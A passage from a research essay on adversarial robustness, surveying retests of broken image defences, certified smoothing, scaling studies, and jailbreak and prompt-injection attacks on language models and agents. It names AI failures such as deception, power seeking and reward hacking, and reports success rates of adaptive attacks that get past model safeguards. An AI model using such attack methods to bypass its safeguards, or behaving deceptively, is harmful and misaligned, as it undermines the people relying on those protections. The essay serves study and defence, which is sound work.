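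### What happened when others tested the defences

Several teams have attacked published defences again to check the reported figures. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten methods they examined for detecting altered images. Six were much weaker than their developers believed even when the attack ignored the detector. Against attacks tailored to each detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

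One of the ten detectors caught 99% of the images altered by simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the detector, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, while wrongly flagging 28% of ordinary images. An attack tailored to the detector defeated it completely. Another detector relied on a quirk of the MNIST dataset. Pixels near the border of MNIST images are almost always zero, and attacks tend to change them.

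Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack on a third detector did badly, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the failure to the function the attack was optimising, whose values varied too widely in size for the search to work. Testers who stopped at this first attack would have reported a fairly successful defence.

In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust against an attacker who knew the whole model. Seven relied on making the gradient unreliable for attackers. Some included a rounding step that has no useful gradient, some added randomness, and others ran such long calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large. The classifiers' errors remained, but standard attacks could no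 longer follow the gradient to them. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training.

Developers then began testing their defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen recent defences they examined, using only techniques that other researchers had already published. Developers had often reused an attack designed for a different defence. The developers of twelve of the thirteen replied and confirmed the results.

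The table lists some of the developers' claims and what later testers found. Each figure is robust accuracy at the attack size specified in the claim.

| Defence | Year of retest | Claimed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing and padding the photograph at random | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Redrawing the photograph with a generative model | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| Coarser encoding of brightness, plus adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
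| Network with deliberate jumps in its output, plus adversarial training | 2020 | 50% | 0.16% |
| Several networks voting through an error-correcting code | 2020 | 57% | 5% |
| Several networks trained to differ from one another | 2020 | 48% | 0% |
| Blending the photograph with others, plus adversarial training | 2020 | 57% | 43.9% |
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues) | 2020 | 47.0% | 44.0% |

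Some of these additions made adversarial training less effective. The coarser encoding lowered robust accuracy to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone, because the developers had trained the network against a weak attack.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported a similar pattern in twelve defences for language models. Most of the developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, which trains the model on examples of attacks, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of adaptive ones. A filter that was somewhat more resistant than the others still let through 71%. The tests differed from one defence to the next, so the defences cannot be ranked by these rates.

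Such counts do not give the share of all defences that would fail, because the testers chose which defences to attack. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, selected ones that illustrated different ideas. Croce and Hein tested a broader sample of 49 models from recent conference papers, and for all but one they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models, about a quarter of the sample, and more than 30 points for eight.

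Even the defences that survive would count as failures in other branches of security. Carlini's slides compare them with ciphers. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken if an attack succeeds with probability $2^{-127}$ when the design allowed only $2^{-128}$. Machine learning researchers respect a defence that fails half the time, and call one broken only when attacks succeed every time.

### Whether better testing sped up progress

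Schwinn and colleagues blame the lack of progress largely on poor evaluation. They argue that researchers pursued higher benchmark scores without testing them rigorously, and so produced many defences that later work could not build on. Croce and Hein similarly complained in 2020 that nobody could judge a new defence without an independent test. Readers can easily overlook a real gain of two points if another paper reports a false gain of twenty.

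Croce and Hein tried to solve this problem with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings are fixed in advance. The model fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. Two of the attacks follow the gradient and shorten their steps when they stop making progress. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth searches at random without using gradients, so it can work on defences that make gradients unreliable.

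The variety is necessary because a single attack can miss most of a classifier's vulnerabilities. One classifier in Croce and Hein's tests kept 89% accuracy against one of the gradient attacks and 0% against the other. A common cause is the usual loss function. Multiplying a network's raw outputs by a large constant leaves its answers unchanged, but can push its confidence so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The attack then has no gradient to follow, even though the classifier is as easy to fool as before. One of AutoAttack's gradient attacks uses a loss that this rescaling does not affect.

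Progress did not accelerate after 2020, though it should have if poor measurement had been the main obstacle. AutoAttack gives comparable figures for both periods. On CIFAR-10, the 2017 classifier from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, the best one that Croce and Hein tested, from 2019, scores 59.53%, and the record in 2024 was 75.28%.

If the classifiers are dated by the year they appeared, the error halved every 4.3 years up to 2019 and every 7.0 years afterwards, which is a slowdown. If the middle figure instead represents the state of the field in 2020, when AutoAttack came out, the error halved every 6.4 years before that and every 5.6 years after, a slight acceleration. Because moving one date by a year reverses the result, this method can't detect a modest effect, though it does make a large one unlikely. Over the whole period from 2017 to 2024, using the better starting figure shortens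 the halving time only from 6.2 years to 5.9.

Better testing may still have helped. If later gains were harder to achieve, progress might have slowed without it. But later researchers also trained on far more images, which could have sped up progress whatever test they used.

The size of the measurement errors is stronger evidence. For the best methods, the errors were always small. AutoAttack lowered the 2019 classifier's score by three points, from 62.5% to 59.53%, and lowered the score of Mądry and colleagues' classifier by the same amount. Without an attack, the two classifiers scored 89.7% and 87.1%, so attacks reduced their scores by about 30 and 43 points. Poor testing wasted a great deal of work on ineffective defences, but it cannot explain why the partly effective ones remained so far from solving the problem.

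AutoAttack also misses some errors. It was tested on four defences that Tramèr and colleagues also studied, and only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to detectors. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore lists each model's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack score, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. In Talluri's survey, a later attack found more errors than AutoAttack in 16 of 20 defended models. Researchers still use AutoAttack, for instance in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026).

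Testers do not need such refined methods for many current systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used methods known for about a decade to make commercial models misread images, with success rates between 22% and 100%. Tests that existed long before these models would have revealed the weakness, so a lack of good tests is a poor explanation for it.

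### Scores that come with a proof

Certified accuracy offers another way to test the measurement explanation. Each proof must still cover every permitted change, but the score no longer depends on how skilled the attacker is.

Exact methods determine whether a harmful change exists. They are slow, as expected for an NP-complete problem, and by 2019 nobody had got them to work on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Conservative methods either prove that no harmful change exists or give no verdict. In 2019 the only certified method shown to work on full-size ImageNet photographs was randomized smoothing, which is conservative. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a stronger guarantee for it than earlier work had.

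Randomized smoothing starts with any classifier $f$ and a photograph $x$. A program makes many copies of the photograph, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and has $f$ label each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label, A, and $p_A$ is the probability that $f$ gives this label to a noisy copy.

Now suppose an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the photograph. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the votes have to stay the same, whatever kind of classifier $f$ is. Cohen and colleagues worked out which $f$ would lose the most votes for A. It is one that divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Even that classifier still gives label A with probability

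$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, and $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the total change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Label A keeps its majority while this probability is above one half, which means for every change smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

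With $\sigma=0.5$, for example, a label that wins 90% of the votes is safe against every change up to 0.64, and one that wins 99% is safe up to 1.16. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so a total change of 1 could mean changing one pixel value from black to fully bright, or changing 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, for two classes, $p_A$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

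The program can't compute $p_A$ exactly, but it can estimate the value by sampling. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, $p_A$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is about $3.8\sigma$. A million copies with the same label would raise the radius only to about $4.3\sigma$. Smoothing thus averages over random noise instead of searching through every permitted change, and the theorem extends the result to every change within the radius.

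Cohen and colleagues got these results on ImageNet in 2019:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

A larger radius requires more noise, and noise hides the details that the classifier needs.

In 2023, FAR.AI reported certified accuracies of 77.8% and 54.6%, which appear to correspond to radii of 0.5 and 1.5. If so, the error at a radius of 0.5 fell from 51% to 22.2% in four years, halving every 3.3 years. That is faster than the progress against attacks on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 1.5, certified accuracy in 2019 must have been between 19% and 37%, which implies that the error has a halving time of 4.8 to 8.5 years.

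The quick progress at the small radius seems to count against the claim that a universal quantifier slows research. It may show that researchers advance faster once they have a score they can trust. But smoothing also changes what they have to improve. The radius depends only on how well $f$ labels photographs with random noise, which is an average-case task, so any advance on it also raises certified accuracy. On this view, the quantifier stopped being an obstacle because a theorem turned the problem into an average-case one.

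Progress is slower at the larger radius even though the score there is just as trustworthy, which suggests that measurement difficulty is not the whole explanation. But this is weak evidence that the worst-case requirement itself slows progress, because the heavier noise makes even the average-case task difficult. A conservative certificate can also fail on a robust classifier, so a low score may reflect a weak proof.

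Smoothing also guarantees little against the usual ImageNet attack, which may change each value by up to 4/255. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, so changing them all that much moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 6.1. In 2019, certified accuracy was only 12% at half that distance.

Other certificates avoid the noise but have their own drawbacks. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) compares the main kinds. One tracks the range of values each layer could produce, which takes too much time and memory for complex networks or large images. Another limits how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. It can be ten times faster than smoothing, but it works with fewer network designs and often certifies smaller changes to the input. Verification software can also be faulty. Talluri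 cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established programs.

Cullen and colleagues also warn that a certificate guarantees only that the answer will stay the same within the radius, not that it is correct. If an attacker has already altered a photograph, the classifier may certify the wrong label. Benchmarks avoid this problem by checking answers against stored labels, which a system in use does not have.

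### Automating the tester

Since certificates cover so little, someone still has to test most defences by attacking them. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool, however sophisticated, could fully do this job. They pointed out that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. A fixed test therefore becomes easier to pass as developers design around it, even unintentionally.

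That argument is weaker against a tester that can study a defence and devise a new attack. Language-model agents are beginning to do this by reading a defence's code, then writing and running an attack. Talluri describes a 2025 benchmark in which agents tried to break published defences. The agent that did best on simplified exercises succeeded on 75% of them, but on only 13% of the defences in their original code. A stronger language model succeeded on 54% of the exercises and 21% of the defences in their original code. The original code was harder because it had unfamiliar libraries, version conflicts and other complications that the exercises left out. Agents have become much better at programming since then, so these rates probably understate their current ability.

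Automated attacks on language models fell short in a similar way. Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of selected cases, while the more than 500 entrants in a competition collectively succeeded in all of the same cases. A developer relying on the search alone would have judged almost a third of those cases secure.

Faster tools can at least identify suspicious results for closer study. Talluri's program, AUTO-ART, checks for spoiled gradients before running compute-intensive attacks, and 92% of the configurations it flagged did have them. It also uses a quick estimate of robustness that takes about a thirtieth as long as a standard gradient attack, although researchers have validated that estimate only on convolutional networks.

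Better automated testers would lower the upper bound on robust accuracy but could not raise the lower bound, so a defence that survived them would still lack a guarantee. They would also test the measurement explanation more fairly than AutoAttack did. If agents could attack every new defence within hours of its release, researchers would abandon bad ideas much sooner. Robust accuracy should then start to rise faster if bad testing had been holding it back.

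## What more data, compute and research labour bought

Robust classification may have progressed slowly only because it had too few images, too little compute or too few researchers. Several groups have measured how much adding these resources improves robustness, in image classifiers and more recently in language models.

### Robustness as a function of scale

Bartoldson and colleagues set their 2024 record on CIFAR-10 while studying how robustness grows with resources. They adversarially trained eight networks of the same general design, with 6 million to 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so they made synthetic images with seven generators of very different quality. The training sets ranged from 5 million to 100 million images, and each network normally saw each image once.

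The results fit a formula that researchers already used for language models:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

Here $L$ is a loss that reflects performance both with and without an attack, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The other letters are constants that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from their results. A larger network makes $A/N^{\alpha}$ smaller and more images make $B/D^{\beta}$ smaller, but neither changes $E$, which depends on image quality. $E$ is about 0.56 for one of the best generators, and would be about 0.48 if the synthetic images were perfect. With perfect images and $10^{25}$ operations, several thousand times the computing used for the record, the predicted loss is 0.53, and $E$ makes up about nine tenths of it.

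The formula also helped them use a fixed amount of computing better. It implied that the previous record network was too large for the amount of data its developers had used. A network less than a third as large, trained on more images with the same amount of computing, scored almost a point higher. The largest run used 500 million training images, counting repeats, and reached 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% without one.

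Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations with these methods. This would occupy 25,000 of the leading processors of the time for 3,000 years. It is nearly a billion times the computation used to set the record, and it would raise accuracy by about 17 points, or less than two points per tenfold increase in computation. The most efficient plan enlarges the network and the dataset at about the same rate, so each would have to grow roughly 30,000-fold, bringing the dataset to trillions of tiny pictures.

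The estimate assumes 2024 methods, and a better method could make it irrelevant. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 paper, still cites the ceiling near 90%.

Scale has helped more on ImageNet. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes AdvXL, a 2024 project that adversarially trained a network of about a billion parameters on about five billion examples. The network classifies 71% of photographs correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4/255, about nine points more than the best network in Bunzel's analysis. This reduces the gap to the best ordinary classifier from 29 points to 20, so a lack of resources explained part of the gap.

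### How clean accuracy compares

Accuracy on unaltered photographs takes much less computing than accuracy under attack. A step of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 takes about nine times as much computing as an ordinary step, because the program has to attack the images before learning from them. The best ordinary classifiers get 0.5% of unaltered photographs wrong, while Bartoldson and colleagues' best network gets 6.3% wrong, and 26.3% when the photographs are attacked.

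Yet clean and robust error seem to shrink at similar rates in adversarially trained networks. The record-setting network had 7.5% lower robust error and 8.3% lower clean error than the smaller, more efficient one. This comparison covers only two networks, but it suggests that robustness improves with scale, though from a much worse starting point.

Scale also helps against damage that isn't tailored to the network. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* combines results for noise, masks and other alterations, which are mostly average-case tests, and finds that the failure rate falls by about 13 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. This figure isn't directly comparable with the two points per tenfold increase in computing on CIFAR-10, but it shows that large networks can gain a good deal of robustness when no opponent adapts to them.

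### When the attack changes the picture

To find out what causes the ceiling near 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test photographs that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team classified these photographs, as did GPT-4, a language model that can read images. The three people later classified the original photographs too.

On average, the people got about 64% of the attacked images right. Assuming they would have got all the other 7,371 test images right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling the formula predicts. Their errors often occurred because the permitted change had altered what the picture showed.

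Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class, because the attack had in effect drawn a different object. The other invalid images no longer showed anything clearly.

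Of the 10,000 test photographs, the network classified 7,371 correctly. It misclassified 1,902 that people could still read and 727 that had lost their meaning, so about 72% of its errors were real. Compared with people's accuracy of 90.46%, the network falls short by 16.75 percentage points, which is 64% of its error. Excluding the 727 meaningless images raises its accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but the remaining error of 20.5% is still more than three times its error on unaltered photographs.

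These figures are rough because all three raters belonged to the research team and CIFAR-10 images are hard to recognise even before an attack. The raters also misclassified the originals of more than a tenth of these 2,629 images, so the attack did not cause all their mistakes.

Invalid images may become more common as classifiers improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. Small changes that exploit a network's quirks no longer work once it is robust, so the attacker has to change what the picture shows.

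The statement of robust CIFAR-10 was therefore precise but slightly wrong. It requires each photograph's original label to remain correct under every change of up to 8/255, but some labels do not. An average-case benchmark can tolerate such a mistake because a few bad labels change the score by only a fraction of a point. Under a worst-case objective, a photograph counts as a failure if even one permitted change makes its label wrong. The flaw is a rival explanation for part of the slow progress, but it mattered because the objective covers every permitted change.

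### What the pixel limit leaves out

The pixel limit also excludes many changes it should allow. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable, but usually changes many brightness values by far more than the limit. Gilmer and colleagues made this criticism in 2018, after finding that well over fifty papers on defences used essentially the same rules. They looked for a real product or service that an attacker could harm only with a change too small to see, and found no compelling example.

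A common justification in these papers was that an attacker could subtly alter a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could just knock the sign down or cover it with a bag. This is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Spammers also have no reason to slightly alter a randomly chosen example, because they can create whatever they like from scratch.

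The pixel limit thus permits some changes that ruin a picture and excludes many harmless ones. Ruling out the ruinous changes would raise the record network's score by about six points. Allowing the harmless ones would probably lower it by more, because the classifier would have to withstand a much larger set of changes. A problem statement that corrected both faults would be more useful, but the classifier would still have to withstand every permitted change, and the requirement would probably be harder to meet.

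### Larger language models

Language models give a separate test of the resources explanation because developers have made them so much larger. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters on text classification tasks with clear right answers, such as telling spam from ordinary email. The main attack used the gradient to choose ten tokens (the word fragments that these models read) and added them to the end of the text.

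Increasing model size alone did not reliably make models harder to fool. When models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, one model was easier to fool than another about one-fiftieth its size. Size made no difference when models had to compare the lengths of two words.

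Adversarial training brought the attack's success rate below 5% at every model size. But if the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep succeeding 2% of the time with less than double its own compute. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so defenders might have the advantage with models larger than any in the study.

Canale's later analysis of the same data, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), estimates that the compute needed to push attack success below 10% grows as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large would therefore need only about four times as much compute for defence. But the estimate covers one attack on one kind of classifier, and Howe and colleagues found that models trained against attack tokens at the end of the text did not reliably withstand the same attack at the beginning,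 whatever their size.

Chatbots and agents show no simple relation between size and robustness either. *HarmBench* (2024) found no correlation between the two within model families, for models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared the 0.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of one model. The larger version was much harder to break with attacks that need a lot of computation, but nearly as easy to break with attacks that need little.

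Comparisons with very small models can also mislead, because a model may be too weak to do what the attacker wants. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), hidden instructions succeeded 0.1% of the time against an agent with 0.6 billion parameters, but that agent completed only 10.2% of its ordinary tasks.

In one large public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 leading models by hiding instructions in emails, web pages and code. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. More capable models did slightly better, but the correlation between capability and attack success was only −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similarly weak relation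 from an earlier competition.

Greater capability may also make each successful attack more useful to the attacker. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when an attack disabled its safeguards, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%.

### Longer reasoning

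Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers can let them do so for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning made two early OpenAI reasoning models more robust without adversarial training. Some tasks had unambiguous answers, such as solving an arithmetic problem despite text that an attacker had written to make the model answer 42.

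On the unambiguous tasks, attacks usually succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. This held even for an automated attacker that had up to 25 attempts and learned from its failures. On requests for harmful information, longer reasoning made little difference to the same attacker's success rate. The attacker often found an innocent-sounding version of the request, which made it unclear whether an answer broke any rule.

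These results are some evidence against the claim, because the defence improved quickly even though the attacker adapted. They also suggest that vague rules cause some of the failures that people attribute to worst-case scoring. But 25 attempts are far from an exhaustive search. When Zaremba and colleagues let an attacker set some of the numbers inside the model freely, which ordinary users can't do, the attack soon succeeded almost every time. In a separate test, 40 people needed an average of 11.0 attempts to break a model at the lowest reasoning level and 22.6 at the highest, which is a useful improvement but not close to a guarantee of security.

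Later results on whether extra reasoning makes models more robust are mixed. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that it does for smaller open models, but found that longer reasoning made models less robust if the attacker could see the reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when training has already made a model fairly robust. In *Safety Paradox* (2026), extra reasoning greatly reduced the success of one fixed attack on OpenAI's models but hardly helped some other models.

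An attacker that had trained against its target was much harder to stop. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an attacking model that trained against GPT-5.6-Terra at medium reasoning effort. Within ten attempts, it succeeded in 48.4% of cases with the target at low effort and 43.6% with the target at high effort. Extra search had similarly failed to protect KataGo from an adversary that had trained against it.

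A June 2026 test of Anthropic's models showed the same difference between old and new attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fixed ways of disguising a harmful request had almost stopped working, while attacks that revised the request after each refusal still succeeded. Newer model versions were not always more robust than older ones.

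### Research by AI agents

Research labour is harder to vary in an experiment than data or compute, but AI agents have made it much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested each one for about 30 minutes on one processor and saw its score. Each team worked for up to 48 hours, at a cost of about $4 per agent per hour.

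The agents made progress on all ten failures. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, says the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect score. The best idea from a human researcher closed 20%. On the seven failures for which people also submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 human researchers could not test and revise their proposals.

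None of the scores that the agents worked to improve involved an adaptive adversary:

| Failure | What the score measured | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Response to harmful requests in three kinds of disguise | Stored attacks |
| Prompt injection | Response to instructions hidden in other text, some from an online game | Stored attacks |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated opinion | None |
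| Deception | Contradicting its own beliefs under pressure | None |
| Hallucination | Claims that a source text does not support | None |
| Power seeking | Harmful choices in text adventures and similar tests | None |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a flawed scoring rule | None |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | None |
| Social bias | Stereotypes in letters and biographies | None |
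| Concealing uncertainty | Confident answers to questions it can't answer | None |

Each score was an average over a fixed set of tests. The agents could not see the test questions, but the questions did not change in response to their methods. Chen and colleagues tested each final method on a separate benchmark, which was also fixed.

A further check, an automated audit called Petri, came closer to testing the repairs against an adversary. Another language model invents new scenarios and talks to the repaired model for up to five turns. It can react to the replies, but it does not train against the repaired model or keep searching until it finds a failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the best method lowered the prompt injection score from 8.7 to 2.1 and the deception score from 7.5 to about 5.7. The repairs therefore worked on some new inputs, but nobody had searched for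 inputs that would defeat them.

Chen and colleagues found signs that such a search would succeed. They gave each of three teams working on jailbreaks only one benchmark. On their own benchmarks, the median agents' best methods closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap to a perfect score. On benchmarks the teams had not seen, the winning methods brought almost no improvement on average. In a similar test on prompt injection, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on its own benchmark but did slightly worse than the original model on one of two others. A method that fails on existing attacks is unlikely to withstand one designed to defeat it.

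Other agents have done well on problems with a clear score. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) used an agent to reduce several failures, including one family of jailbreaks. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

These studies support the average-case half of the claim, since cheap labour quickly improved scores that were precise, fast to compute and fixed. They don't show that more labour would solve worst-case problems. Fast measurement could also explain the result. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after a model has worked for days, because each experiment would take so long.

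A direct test would give the same agents the same budget but score them against a second team that could train a new attack after every repair. If the defending agents still improved their score within hours, that would be strong evidence that a shortage of labour had been the main obstacle to robustness.

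## Worst-case problems that were solved

Researchers can make progress on a problem even when it combines a universal quantifier with an adaptive adversary. A cipher, for example, has to protect every message against opponents who know its design and change their methods whenever one fails, yet banks and browsers have ciphers they can trust. Researchers have also solved worst-case problems in games, software and mathematics, and progress on some of these was faster than on image classification.

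### A cipher that has held since 2001

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes using a secret key that sender and receiver share. NIST adopted it in 2001 after a public competition. In the slides for *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini contrasts AES with defences for neural networks. He calls AES "basically perfect" and notes that it took less than six years to develop, whereas researchers had worked on neural network defences for longer than that and were still publishing ones that undergraduates could break.

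AES-128, the most common version of the AES cipher, has $2^{128}$ possible keys. In 2011 cryptographers found a way to recover the key in about $2^{126.1}$ steps, roughly a quarter of the work of trying every key, and nobody has improved on that by much. At a billion billion steps a second, the attack would take about three trillion years.

Part of the explanation is that the designers chose components they could analyse. AES-128 passes each block through ten rounds. A round replaces every byte using a fixed table, shuffles the bytes, mixes them in groups of four and adds key material. In a differential attack, the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and looks for differences in the output that turn up too often. A given change to one byte leads to any particular change in the table's output with probability at most $2^{-6}$. The mixing step spreads changes so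 well that over any four rounds at least 25 table lookups receive a changed byte. If the rounds act independently, any single path that a difference can take through four rounds therefore has a probability of at most

$$(2^{-6})^{25}=2^{-150}.$$

A block has only $2^{128}$ possible values, so an attacker could never collect enough pairs to notice such a path. The bound holds for every path, and the designers derived it by counting, without running any attacks.

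However, the bound covers only one family of attacks. Nobody has proved that AES resists all attacks. Proving that even one cipher stays secure as its keys grow longer would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. People trust AES because attempts to break it have failed, and they trust robust classifiers for the same reason.

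AES has a much larger margin, though. Cryptographers measure it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an AI-designed attack on seven of the ten rounds that is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. The attack still requires the victim to encrypt about $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choice, and it does not work on the full cipher. IT Masters Mag's *Meta analiza AEGIS-128L con AI sin romper su cifrado* reports that Meta's AI models improved the attacks on reduced versions of AEGIS-128L, a cipher built from AES rounds, but that all 17 strategies they tried on the full version failed.

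A cipher designer can increase the security margin by adding rounds, which slows encryption a little but makes the known attacks require vastly more computation. Classifier designers have no comparable option, since a tenfold increase in computing raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by less than two percentage points.

Attackers can study a cipher's design for decades, but the user then draws a new key at random. The security of AES is therefore worst-case over attackers and average-case over keys. In the usual tests of image classifiers, the defender has no secret. Adding randomness to the defense, for example by resizing photographs at random, has been a poor substitute for one.

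### The ciphers that failed

AES has also withstood attack. SIKE, a candidate in a later NIST competition, was completely broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop. HAWK, a digital signature scheme, had withstood two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview found an unnoticed symmetry in its mathematics in about 60 hours of work. According to Anthropic, this reduced the number of steps needed to break the smallest version from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on a benchmark of 191 code-breaking tasks, five AI models each broke between six and 12 full-strength schemes. Even a security proof like the ones that grew out of Ajtai's work on lattices only shows that a scheme is secure if some other problem is hard.

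Long-trusted assumptions of that kind can be false. For about 25 years, most computer scientists believed the exponential time hypothesis, under which every method for solving certain logic puzzles takes exponentially longer as the puzzles gain variables. Port's *OpenAI tehisaru kummutas eksponentsiaalse aja hüpoteesi* describes how an OpenAI model refuted it. A similar result from Anthropic followed a few hours later. Thousands of papers had relied on the hypothesis. The refutation doesn't directly weaken AES, but it is a good reason not to treat decades of failed attempts as proof.

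How quickly AES matured depends on the starting date. The competition that produced it followed more than twenty years of public attacks on an earlier standard, and its designers already knew about differential attacks. In an earlier talk, Carlini (2021) compares research on adversarial examples to cryptography before Claude Shannon, who published his mathematical theory of secrecy in 1949. AES took 52 years if we count from that theory. Cryptography therefore shows that an adaptive adversary doesn't make a problem hopeless, but it is weak evidence that such problems can be solved quickly.

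### Poker and an exact worst-case score

Games provide a cleaner test because a program's worst result is sometimes computable. Let $u(\sigma,o)$ be the average winnings of a strategy $\sigma$ against an opponent $o$, and let $v$ be the value of the game, the amount that perfect play earns. The exploitability of the strategy is

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma)=v-\min_{o}u(\sigma,o).$$

When the players alternate seats, poker has a value of zero, so a strategy's exploitability is the most that any opponent can win against it per hand on average. This includes an opponent who knows the strategy perfectly.

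Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, describe how they brought this number almost to zero, a result they first announced in 2015. Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. It has $3.19\times10^{14}$ points at which a player must decide something. Their program played against itself and kept a running total of regret for each action $a$ at each of these points:

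$$R_t(a)=\max\{0,\;R_{t-1}(a)+v_t(a)-\bar v_t\}.$$

Here $v_t(a)$ is what the action would have earned in round $t$, and $\bar v_t$ is what the program's current mixture of actions earned. In the next round, the program chose each action with probability proportional to its regret. Because regret never drops below zero, an action that has long looked bad can return as soon as it becomes useful. When both sides have little regret, exploitability is low, meaning that neither could gain much by switching to another strategy.

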